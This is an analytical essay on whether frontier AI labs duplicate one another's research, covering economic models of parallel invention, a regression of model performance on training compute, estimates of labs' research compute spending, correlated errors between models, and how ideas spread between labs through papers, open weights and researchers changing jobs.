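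In 2012, Google applied for a patent on a way to provide content to several linked devices. The patent office rejected all twelve claims because Yahoo, Microsoft and Comscore had made similar inventions at about the same time. *Coordination Frictions and Economic Growth* (Gabrovski, 2017) gives this as a recent example of simultaneous invention, which has a long history. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray applied for telephone patents within hours of each other in 1876.

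Such coincidences show only part of the overlap, because historians rarely record teams that tried the same thing and failed. But they don't show that the overlap is excessive, since even sensible parallel attempts will sometimes succeed at the same time. In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin proved that competitors in their model choose projects that are more alike than they should be.

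Two teams each choose from a range of projects. Conventional projects are cheaper or more likely to succeed than unusual ones, but the more similar the teams' choices are, the more often they succeed or fail together. Society benefits only from the better of the two results, while each team wants to win. If one team chooses a project less like its rival's, the rival is more likely to succeed when that team fails. This benefits society, but the team earns nothing from its rival's success, so both teams stay too close to the conventional approach.

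A numerical example makes this clearer. Suppose two labs can use a popular approach that has a 30% chance of working, and that works for both or for neither. The prize is again worth 10, and they split it if both succeed, so each expects to earn 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. One of them could switch to an unrelated approach with a 15% chance. It would then earn 10 if it alone succeeded and 5 if both did:

0.15 × (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5) = 1.275.

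The switch would raise the chance that at least one lab succeeds from 30% to 40.5%. But the lab that switched would earn less, so it doesn't switch. It would switch only if the other approach had at least an 18% chance of working. If the two approaches cost the same, the switch would benefit society at any chance above zero.

The revenue that runners-up earn in AI makes this problem worse, because labs have less reason to try a different approach when matching a competitor is nearly as profitable as beating it. Suppose the market is big enough for two successful labs to earn 8 each, so that staying with the popular approach is worth 2.4 to a lab. The lab would not switch to an unrelated approach with a 25% chance of success, even though switching would raise the chance of at least one success to 47.5%.

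The proof depends on unusual projects being worse in some way. Das and Klein describe an earlier model, by Bhattacharya and Mookherjee, in which unusual projects have no such disadvantage. In that model, as long as the companies were alike and not too averse to risk, they specialised as much as possible, which was also best for society. AI is probably closer to the model with the disadvantage, because labs have spent years adapting their software and skills to the standard network design, and a lab that abandons it has to rebuild much of that.

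Dasgupta and Maskin also showed that competitors spend too much on improving their own results and, in many cases, take too much risk. Those findings suggest that companies do too much research, while the finding about similarity suggests they do too little of the unusual kind. Dasgupta and Maskin did not settle which effect is larger, and they stressed that "parallelism need not imply waste."

Companies can also collide when all the ideas look equally good. Gabrovski assumed that each company picks one idea without knowing what the others have picked. If there are θ companies per idea on average, a share e<sup>−θ</sup> of the ideas gets no attention at all, and the share of innovations that duplicate another is

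1 − (1 − e<sup>−θ</sup>) ÷ θ.

Gabrovski estimated θ from the share of US patent applications that are granted, about 61%. This gives θ = 1.09, which means that companies ignore 33.7% of ideas in any year and that 39% of innovations are duplicates. Perfect coordination would raise economic growth from about 1.75% a year to 2.65%.

The 39% is the share of patent applications that didn't lead to a patent. The model treats all of these as duplicates, but applications fail for many other reasons, so the figure doesn't measure duplication. The neglected ideas also remain available, so the immediate harm is a delay. Despite the duplication, the economy in the model does too little research. A planner who couldn't tell companies which ideas to choose would still want more companies to take part because fewer ideas would go untried, even though the share of duplicates would rise to 52%.

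A few large labs can duplicate almost as much work as thousands of separate companies, even if each lab keeps its own teams from repeating one another. Suppose five labs each choose 20 different ideas at random from a list of 100. The chance that all five miss a given idea is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33%, so their 100 projects would test only about 67 ideas, almost the same result as in Gabrovski's model. Two labs choosing 50 each would test about 75. Real labs don't choose at random. They read the same papers, which probably pushes them towards the same ideas, but they can also avoid areas where a rival is clearly ahead.

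Patents can cause crowding too. Choi and Gerlach modelled products that need several inventions, which different companies might own. In their model, a company with one patent can demand payment from a rival that has developed the rest, so companies all rush to claim the easiest part first. This argument has little force in AI because patents matter little between frontier labs.

Competition can also reduce crowding. Letina found that when companies compete more intensely, they try a wider variety of projects and duplicate one another less. This may be because competition makes a shared success less profitable. In the example of the popular approach, if the two labs would earn only 1 each after a shared success instead of 5, either would switch to an unrelated approach with as little as a 4% chance of working. A price war between labs with equally good models would therefore encourage them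 to try different approaches, while comfortable profits for all of them would encourage duplication.

Having more companies differs from having fiercer competition. Letina found in an earlier version of the paper that adding companies tends to increase both the variety of projects and duplication, and showed in the later version that a merger reduces both. Merging two labs would stop them repeating some of each other's work, but it would also end some projects that nobody else was trying.

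## The case that frontier progress depends mainly on the leading lab's own compute

If the frontier advances mainly when one lab trains a model with more compute than before, it matters much less whether rival labs repeat one another's work. On this view, other labs' spending has little effect on the leader's progress, so forecasters should track the largest training run rather than the industry's total compute.

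Rivals buy chips that the leader could have used. Epoch AI estimated that at the end of 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute, and that Google DeepMind and Meta's frontier lab had roughly another 15%. If the leader had 10% and the other four had 30%, taking over all their chips would quadruple its compute. But Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report in the November 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief* that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If total compute grows at that rate, a lab that keeps its share would also quadruple its compute in about 18 months.

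### A regression on 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, provide the main statistical evidence for this position. They collected data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each one they had an estimate of its training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning. They then fitted this equation:

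log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log<sub>10</sub>(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder.

The odds of a score of 80% are 80 to 20, or 4, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. This scale accounts for gains getting harder as scores approach 100%. The coefficient of 0.79 means that ten times as much compute multiplies the odds by about 2.2, which would raise a model's score from 50% to 69%.

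The period effect measures how much better later models perform than first-year models with the same compute. Mertens and colleagues interpret it as shared algorithmic progress, meaning methods the whole field has adopted. The developer effect is a company's lasting advantage over small developers, the "secret sauce" of the title. The remainder covers whatever is specific to a single model.

Dividing an effect by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result gives the equivalent multiple of compute. The effect for the last period is 0.69, and 10<sup>0.69/0.79</sup> is about 7.5, so a developer in early 2023 would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute to match a model from late 2024. The developer advantages range from 2.3-fold for DeepSeek to about 61-fold for Microsoft, which mostly released small models. Within a single developer, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency gets 41 times as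 much out of its compute as one at the 10th percentile.

These are large multiples, but compute grew far more. The best model in the first period of the data was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30% after an adjustment for lucky guesses. The best in the last period was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 85% and used 5,000 times as much compute, according to the estimate in the data.

| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
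|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 |
| Shared algorithmic progress | +0.7 |
| Developer's advantage | +0.3 |
| Remainder | −1.3 |
| Total (after rounding) | +2.5 |

Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute, which they summarise as 80–90% at the frontier. From Llama 2 to GPT-4.5, the score rose by less than the added compute alone would have raised it, because GPT-4.5 was inefficient for an OpenAI model and Llama 2 was efficient for a Meta one. The researchers conclude that a company is unlikely to stay in the lead without better access to compute than its competitors.

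The 80–90% figure applies only to the best models. Across all 809 models, compute accounts for about a third of the differences in performance, and almost half is unexplained. Methods also matter much more for small models. In early 2023, the smallest model from a major developer to reach a score of 15% took about 10<sup>23.1</sup> FLOP to train. A later one took 10<sup>21.4</sup>, a 50-fold reduction. Shared progress and company advantages contributed about equally to this reduction. With small developers included, the reduction is close to 8,000-fold.

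### What rivals may have supplied

The equation doesn't include rivals' compute. Any benefit OpenAI gets from Google's experiments is mostly counted in the period effect, along with gains from universities, data suppliers and OpenAI's own publications. The study therefore can't show that rivals contributed little, because it doesn't identify who discovered what.

The shared 7.5-fold gain is the part that labs may have supplied to one another. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the gain equals around 15 months of that growth. Without it, GPT-4.5 would have scored about 73% instead of 85%.

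Experiments with public methods also suggest that shared progress matters. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on combinations of public recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over that period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Any lab could have used these improvements. But the largest runs used only 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, and gains at that size may not carry over to the frontier.

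The 41-fold spread within companies could also support the case for parallel effort. If training outcomes are even partly unpredictable, the best model from several labs training at the frontier will be better than the best from one lab training alone. If the spread were pure luck and applied to the largest runs, the best of five labs' models would typically beat an average one by as much as a fivefold increase in compute would. The real advantage is surely smaller, since much of the spread must come from deliberate specialisation and errors in the compute estimates.

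Methods that make small models efficient can later be used in frontier models, because labs try most ideas on small models first. The study counts such a method as a gain below the frontier even if the leading lab uses it in its next large training run.

### How much the frontier's compute really grew

The argument depends mostly on the 5,000-fold growth in compute, which greatly overstates growth at the frontier. Llama 2 70B was the best model in the study's data for the first period, but OpenAI had already released GPT-4, a much stronger model, in March 2023. According to *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, GPT-4.5 used ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. Measured from GPT-4, then, growth in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds in the study's equation, only slightly more than the 0.69 from shared progress.

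The estimate for GPT-4.5 also looks too high. Mertens and colleagues calculated training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (pieces of text). OpenAI publishes neither figure for its large models, so they used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which they acknowledge are very uncertain. The result for GPT-4.5 was about 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, as the largest known training run, and in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) it guesses that GPT-4.5 used slightly less compute than that. If so, compute grew at most about 600-fold from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5.

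Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai estimates. The best model was then DeepSeek V3, with about 80 times Llama 2's compute. Compute still contributed most, at 1.5 log-odds, but shared progress contributed 0.7, nearly half as much. (The components in their table for this comparison don't add up to the total it gives, so the ratio is only rough.)

Their results for large models support the same conclusion. They split 122 models from major developers into a smaller and a larger half by training compute. Ten times as much compute added 1.10 to the log-odds in the smaller half but only 0.47 in the larger half, where shared progress added 0.80. By their conversion, shared progress among the larger models had the same effect as using about 50 times as much compute, rather than 7.5 times. The 50-fold estimate uses only 61 models and could be far off, but it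 shows how much the answer depends on which models one includes.

The estimate of shared progress also calls for caution for other reasons. All of the 7.5-fold gain appears between the first and second periods and none between the second and third, which is implausible. Many of the 809 models are adaptations of the same base models rather than separate training runs. The estimated developer advantages of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the companies that matter most here, are so imprecise that they could be zero.

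The finding that compute matters more than shared methods holds on a test of hard mathematics problems as well as on MMLU-Pro. On the mathematics test, compute accounted for 73% of the best model's performance, and shared progress was worth an 11-fold increase in compute. The study's largest gap is its exclusion of ten reasoning models, which OpenAI and others had trained to work through a problem before answering. Mertens and colleagues left them out because they had no data on the compute these models use while reasoning. With these models included, frontier progress depended less on scale, but compute was still the largest factor.

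### Ideas that need scale

A defender of the third position can reply that many shared ideas are valuable only because somebody scaled them up. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the 2025 paper behind the earlier comparison of transformers with older networks. The paper estimates that pretraining became 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025, given how much compute actually grew. If training runs had stayed at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, the gain would have been only 155-fold. A group of small changes that should have multiplied efficiency by 3.5, judging by their separate effects, multiplied it by only 1.3 together.

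Scale also makes good ideas easier to find. As Forethought points out, even a badly built transformer would clearly beat the older design in a large enough run. The lab with the most compute would then eventually discover such ideas on its own, and would gain the most from them.

That reply shows that ideas and compute depend on each other, but not that the gains should be attributed to compute. A lab needs both such an idea and the scale to use it to get much of the gain. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, also guesses that AI companies measure algorithmic progress every few months, and over such short intervals growing compute would inflate the measured gains only slightly.

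An idea that works better at scale makes additional compute look more productive, so a regression can easily credit compute with gains that came from the idea. Mertens and colleagues tested for this and found that their estimate of the gain from a tenfold increase in compute rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data are too noisy to show whether the effect exists.

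### The frontier after March 2025

The study's data end just before the leading labs greatly expanded reinforcement learning. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, although Epoch AI estimates that it used less training compute. Epoch AI calculated that the new reasoning methods let a lab cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. It also noted that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute.

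Larger pretraining runs still improved models. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* used eight Llama 3 models of different sizes to predict how GPT-4.5 should compare with GPT-4, and found that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as predicted. But a larger run was no longer the cheapest way to get a better model. 机器之心 reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, while GPT-4.5 scored 137 despite its better pretraining loss.

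Anthropic's disclosures of December 2026 are further evidence against the simple version of the third position. IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that some Claude models trained with less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP had advanced the frontier, and that McCandlish attributed much of the recent improvement to algorithms. Kaplan thought that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a single run. But McCandlish said only that "most" models were below that threshold, and Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply posted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that algorithmic progress makes up 60% to 80% of all AI progress, roughly the reverse of the split that Mertens and colleagues found at the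 frontier.

This evidence better fits a revised claim that progress depends mainly on the leader's total research compute, rather than the compute in its largest training run. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. Epoch AI cites projections that OpenAI's spending on research compute would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even as the compute used to train its flagship model fell. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic credited its own researchers for Mythos Preview's unusually fast improvement in 2026, but says more training compute probably helped.

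Progress at the frontier tends to follow one lab at a time. In late 2026 the blogger nostalgebraist broke down Epoch AI's capability index by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, but the acceleration came from OpenAI, and Anthropic's models showed no sign of it. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed in late 2025, and it then caught up and took the lead. nostalgebraist suspects that both accelerations came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. If so, Anthropic took the lead partly by using a method that a rival had first shown to work.

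## How much the labs' research overlaps

If nostalgebraist is right about when each lab adopted large-scale reinforcement learning, OpenAI and Anthropic were doing noticeably different research in 2024. Outsiders could tell only because both labs eventually released models that used the method. Most of what a lab tries never reaches a released model, so outsiders would miss most of any repetition between labs.

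### Where duplication could hide

Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs took only 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. The figures for two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6% and 12.3%. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute that year, so roughly $4.5 billion of it paid for exploration.

Labs also do few large final runs. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), only three notable models in a typical year have used more than a tenth of the largest model's compute. Even if OpenAI's final runs in 2024 had taught the industry nothing, they would have wasted less than a tenth of the company's research compute budget, so any large-scale waste would have to be in the experiments.

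MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared a year of that spending with the models each company released over a year starting one quarter later, because a lab pays for research some months before the release. They converted each model's training compute into dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilisation) × price per chip-hour.

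Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that training achieves. Denain and Wu assumed utilisation of 15–35% for pretraining and less for reinforcement learning. They also assumed a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour.

The error bars are wide. The 90% interval for the cost of training Hailuo 02, one of MiniMax's video models, runs from $5 million to $51 million, or 4% to 36% of the company's $141 million research compute budget. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%, but this estimate is too low because the budget still includes whatever MiniMax spent on developing them.

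The 9.6% estimate for OpenAI depends on press reports of documents the company showed investors in September 2024. Epoch AI added $3 billion of training compute to $2 billion of research compute. The $2 billion is a guess, because $1 billion was reported as one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years", and Epoch AI assumed two. If the cost was spread over three years, the share for final runs would be about 8%. Most of the final-run cost comes from GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI assumed used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. The middle of those ranges gives a cost of around $390 million.

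All these percentages refer to spending. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because jobs fail, wait in queues and need debugging. If OpenAI's exploration used chips half as efficiently as its final runs did, the final runs would have accounted for about 18% of the calculations but 9.6% of the spending.

Denain and Wu expected followers to put a larger share of their research compute into final runs because they can skip much of the leaders' exploration. MiniMax fits this prediction, at least when Hailuo is included, and Anthropic has said that MiniMax trained on more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. Z.ai doesn't fit, because its share is close to OpenAI's. It spent about $190 million on exploration, perhaps rediscovering what the leaders had kept secret, pursuing its own ideas, or both. Three companies are too few to settle whether followers save on experiments.

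MiniMax and Z.ai also add little to the total. Their combined research compute budgets were about 7% of OpenAI's, so only duplication among the largest labs could be large enough to affect a forecast.

### Newer figures

This table gives later estimates of how much compute goes to research as a whole. Epoch AI derived the Anthropic figures from reports in The Information and took the others from company filings and its earlier work on OpenAI.

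| Company and period | Research compute | Compute for serving users | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The share of OpenAI's compute used for research fell to about half in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). It also estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier lab 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These numbers set a rough upper limit on duplication. If all five labs divided their compute in the same way, and the other four only repeated OpenAI's experiments, 72% of their combined research compute would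 go to repeated experiments.

Anthropic filed for its stock-market listing in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that the company spent that amount in the first half of the year, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, but does not divide it between research and serving users. R&D World puts Anthropic's research and development spending over the same six months at $9.74 billion, which must include much besides compute. The two figures add up to $1.7 billion more than the company's operating costs of about $17.0 billion, so at least that much must be counted in both. If both figures come from the same accounts, Anthropic therefore spent between $1.7 billion and $8.9 billion on research compute in the half-year.

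That range is too wide to update the 2024 breakdown, and it doesn't separate final runs from exploration. A rough calculation suggests that final runs are still the smaller part. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter and almost $19 billion in the first nine months. Most of the year's Claude models used less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in their final runs. Ten final runs of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP each would cost $1.7 billion to $3.4 billion at the prices above. If half of the $19 billion went to research, those ten runs would take 18% to 36% of that half.

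### What the models' mistakes show

Outsiders can compare the labs' models but not their experiments. If models from different labs fail on the same questions, one possible reason is that the labs did similar research.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, Song, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested the best models from OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek and Anthropic on 1,125 questions drawn from real research tasks in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. In chemistry and physics, the correlation between any two models' scores across tasks was above 0.8. All four models made the same mistake on 4 of 22 questions about producing metal-organic frameworks, a class of porous crystals. If each model had answered 70% of those questions correctly and their errors had been independent, all four would have failed together on about one question in 120.

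Part of this correlation must come from some tasks being harder than others. GPT-5 scored 85% on planning chemical syntheses and 23% on working out a molecule's structure from a type of spectrum. If interpreting spectra is hard for any language model, every lab's models will score lower on it, however different the labs' research is.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models pick the same wrong option when both answer a multiple-choice question wrongly, which depends less on question difficulty. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Across 349 models on another, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

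Coming from the same company raised two models' agreement surprisingly little, by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second, after Kim and colleagues accounted for other similarities they could measure. The more accurate two models were, the more often they made the same mistake. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend using a different measure, which adjusts for chance agreement.

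*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events, a test closer to judgement than to recall. The correlation between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. But forecasters with the same information will make correlated errors even if they reason differently. For example, if an event that looked 10% likely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction.

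A second company's model does add some variety. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between models from different families. For n forecasters whose errors have an average correlation r, the equivalent number of independent forecasters is

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r).

Ten copies of one model are therefore worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten forecasters with the cross-family correlation are worth about 2.2.

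That formula applies to averaging opinions, but research doesn't average the labs' results. If four labs fail and a fifth finds a technique that works, the fifth can see that it works despite the other failures. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, worse than the best single model at 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4% of them. The 98.4% figure is the relevant one for a search in which anyone can recognise a success, and it makes the group look much more useful.

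On multiple-choice tests, guessing inflates the share of questions that at least one model gets right. With four options per question, at least one of 15 models choosing at random would be right 98.7% of the time. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) covers 67 models and reports that almost every question in a multiple-choice set of hard science questions was answered correctly by at least one of them. When the models had to write their own answers to the same material, there were some questions that none of them got right. The written version is the closer comparison to AI research, because a lab looking for a better training method doesn't have a list of four options to choose from.

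### Why similar models don't prove similar research

Errors in a test's answer key can make good models look alike. Suppose the key is wrong for 3% of four-option questions, and that models make independent mistakes and pick wrong options at random. If two models each know 60% of the answers, they will give the same answer on 36% of the questions where both are marked wrong. If each knows 95%, that figure rises to 89%, because most of their marked errors are correct answers to questions where the key is wrong. This effect could explain at least some of the growing similarity between better models, without any change in how the labs work.

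The labs also train on much of the same public internet, buy data and practice tasks from some of the same vendors, and try to score well on the same well-known tests. Distillation makes models alike too. Song and colleagues thought the errors they found were more plausibly caused by similar training data and objectives than by similar designs. So two labs could run different experiments on network design and still produce models with the same gaps in their knowledge of chemistry.

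An experiment in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows that error correlations are a poor way to identify shared research. The paper studies models that grade other models' answers. Two of these graders were trained from the same base model with the same procedure and differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the order of chance events during training. The correlation between their errors was 0.36 to 0.39, which is far below 1 and only moderately higher than the average of 0.24 between different models in the same comparison. An outsider who saw a correlation of 0.3 between two labs' models therefore couldn't tell whether the labs had done the same work.

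Different methods can also fail in the same places. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes programs that twelve models wrote for 224 problems. The programs varied in structure but frequently failed on the same inputs. Having them vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if they had failed independently.

The methods that labs publish are more direct evidence, and they do differ. When a language model writes, it draws on earlier text through a mechanism called attention, which keeps a set of numbers in memory for every earlier word or word fragment. This takes a lot of memory for long texts. Meta and DeepSeek both worked on this problem but took different approaches. Meta's Llama 3 had groups of attention units share the same stored numbers, a method that Google researchers had published in 2023. DeepSeek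 compressed the numbers into a much shorter list, a technique it called multi-head latent attention and introduced with its V2 model in 2024.

DeepSeek also introduced a reinforcement learning method that other developers soon adopted. A common approach trains a second network to predict how well the model should do on each task, then rewards the model for doing better than predicted. Group relative policy optimisation, which DeepSeek described in 2024, drops the second network. The model attempts the same problem several times, and training compares each attempt with the group's average. If two of eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct ones count as 0.75 above it and the others as 0.25 below. The original method then rescales these numbers. The two graders that differed only in their random seed were both trained with this technique.

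These cases, along with Moonshot's Attention Residuals, show that labs don't all try the same things. They can't show how often labs differ, because they come from companies that publish their methods and mostly concern ideas that worked. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose much less. Companies are also more likely to publish a method that looks new than routine tests of data mixtures, and routine tests are probably where labs overlap most.

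### What overlap does to the chance of success

The effect of overlap is easier to calculate than its size. Let p be the chance that one attempt at a problem succeeds, and n the number of labs. With probability ρ, all the labs are in effect making the same attempt, so they succeed or fail together, and the chance of success is just p. Otherwise their attempts are independent. The chance that at least one lab succeeds is then

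ρp + (1 − ρ)(1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>).

With p = 0.3, n = 5 and ρ = 0.5, this gives 57%, as in the earlier example. The next table shows other degrees of overlap and adds a harder problem on which each attempt has a 5% chance of success.

| Overlap ρ | Chance of success, p = 30% | Equivalent independent labs | Chance of success, p = 5% | Equivalent independent labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 5.0 | 23% | 5.0 |
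| 0.25 | 70% | 3.4 | 18% | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 57% | 2.3 | 14% | 2.9 |
| 0.75 | 43% | 1.6 | 9% | 1.9 |
| 1 | 30% | 1.0 | 5% | 1.0 |

One can also read ρ as the share of research problems on which all the labs make the same attempt. This share may be high for obvious steps, such as adding compute to a method that already works, and low for small technical tricks.

Overlap reduces what each lab after the first adds to (1 − ρ) times what it would add if all the attempts were independent. When a success is worth ten times the cost of an attempt and p = 0.3, the best number of labs is four without overlap. At ρ = 0.5 it is two, because a third would add only 0.74 times the cost of its attempt. At that level of overlap, the chance of success can't exceed 65% however many labs join, because half the time they all make the same attempt.

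The formula treats overlap as all or nothing, but in practice some labs may follow one approach while others follow a second. Suppose three of the five labs always use one approach and the other two always use another. Four of the ten possible pairs of labs then overlap, and setting ρ to 0.4 gives a 62% chance of success. The true chance is 51%, because the labs are trying only two approaches. Language models' errors have a similar pattern. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* found that the share of open-ended questions every model got wrong was 2.5 to 8.3 times what the correlations between pairs of models implied. Knowing how often pairs of labs overlap is therefore not enough to work out what five labs achieve together.

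The error correlations of 0.4 and 0.8 are also unsuitable as values of ρ, because they describe finished models' answers, while ρ describes which research ideas the labs try.

### What the labs would have to disclose

Nobody outside the labs has measured how often they repeat one another's experiments. The value ρ = 0.5 is illustrative, and the evidence on released models and published methods is compatible with much higher or lower values.

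If labs reported how they split their research compute spending among small experiments, large trial runs, synthetic data and final runs, outsiders could at least see how much money goes to the categories where repetition is likely. Denain and Wu, for instance, count generating synthetic data as exploration in their estimate, but much of it is closer to production than to testing ideas.

Measuring repetition directly would require records of individual experiments. Labs could give a trusted outside body a confidential list of every experiment above a certain cost, with the idea it tested, the date, the compute used and the result. Suppose one lab lists 200 ideas, another lists 150, and 60 appear on both lists. The overlap is 30% of the first lab's ideas and 40% of the second's. But only the second test of each shared idea is a repeat, so at most 60 of the 350 tests, or 17%, are redundant.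 The redundant share of compute could be much lower if most of the repeated experiments used little compute.

Some of those 60 repeats would have been worthwhile. To identify them, the outside body would need to know whether the second lab had already heard the first lab's result, whether it tested the idea at a larger scale or on different data, and whether the two results agreed. It would also need lists from all the major labs, because of the problem with pairs. The lists would have to include failed experiments, which labs have the most reason to keep to themselves.

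A cheaper but less reliable option is to survey researchers who have worked at two frontier labs. They could estimate how many of the new lab's projects had a close counterpart at the old one, without naming any projects. Their answers would depend on their memory and on which teams they had worked in, and confidentiality agreements might stop some from taking part.

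## How ideas and results pass between labs

A researcher who moves from one frontier lab to another brings some of what the first lab learned. Results also pass between labs through papers, rumours and released models. This matters because copying a result usually takes fewer resources than finding it. Suppose a technique takes 100 units of compute to find, counting failed attempts, and 20 to reproduce from a full description. Five labs that each find it alone use 500 units. If one finds it and the other four copy it, they use 180 in total, which leaves 320 for new work. If the four get only a hint, and each then needs 60 units, the total is 340. If the description arrives after the four have finished their own searches, it saves no compute.

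### Papers and open-weight models

A research paper can pass on a whole method, which any lab can start using the day the paper appears. The transformer and DeepSeek's reinforcement learning method both spread this way. Large labs benefit as well as small ones. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), companies with plenty of compute still follow the academic literature.

The main obstacle is that labs choose what to publish. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave the model's test scores but not its size, training data or training method. Competitors learned little from it except that a model that good was possible. Even a paper with full details usually leaves out the versions the researchers tried and abandoned.

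When a lab publishes a model's weights, its rivals get a working model and can see the exact design of the network, but they don't get the training data or the records of the experiments behind it. DeepSeek built small versions of its reasoning model R1 from other companies' weights, including those of Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models, so it didn't have to pretrain small models of its own.

The best open models are weaker than the leading labs' models, so their weights are most useful to labs that are further behind. A leading lab has little use for a weaker model, but it can still take a good technique from one. Methods can therefore spread in both directions, even when capabilities mostly go from the leaders to the followers.

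Companies also change their minds about openness. In July 2024 Meta's chief executive published an essay in favour of open models. Epoch AI reports that by April 2026 Meta was expected to keep its next model closed at first and perhaps offer open versions later. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models, citing DeepSeek's R1 as a reason. Alibaba publishes most of its models but keeps the best ones closed. A forecast that assumes open models will spread discoveries therefore depends on business decisions that can change within a year or two.

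### Researchers who change employer

Researchers who change jobs are probably the best source of information about what failed at other labs. Someone who spent a year on a method that didn't work knows how large the test runs were, which settings the team tried, and whether the idea was bad or the team just ran out of time.

Several prominent researchers moved in 2026. Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the transformer paper and co-leader of Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI in June. The same week, John Jumper, who led the work on the protein-structure model AlphaFold, left Google for Anthropic (Southern, *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*, 2026). A month earlier, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had joined Anthropic's pretraining team (钛媒体, *三天内连失两位传奇*, 2026).

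Shazeer's career shows how much companies will pay for this kind of knowledge. He left Google in 2021 after it refused to release a chatbot, and started Character.AI. Huxiu's *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026) reports that Google brought him back in 2024 through a deal worth about $2.7 billion. The deal also covered a technology licence and other staff, so the money wasn't for him alone. Less than two years later he left again to lead OpenAI's research on model architecture. Google keeps the results he produced there, but he takes his knowledge of many of them to OpenAI.

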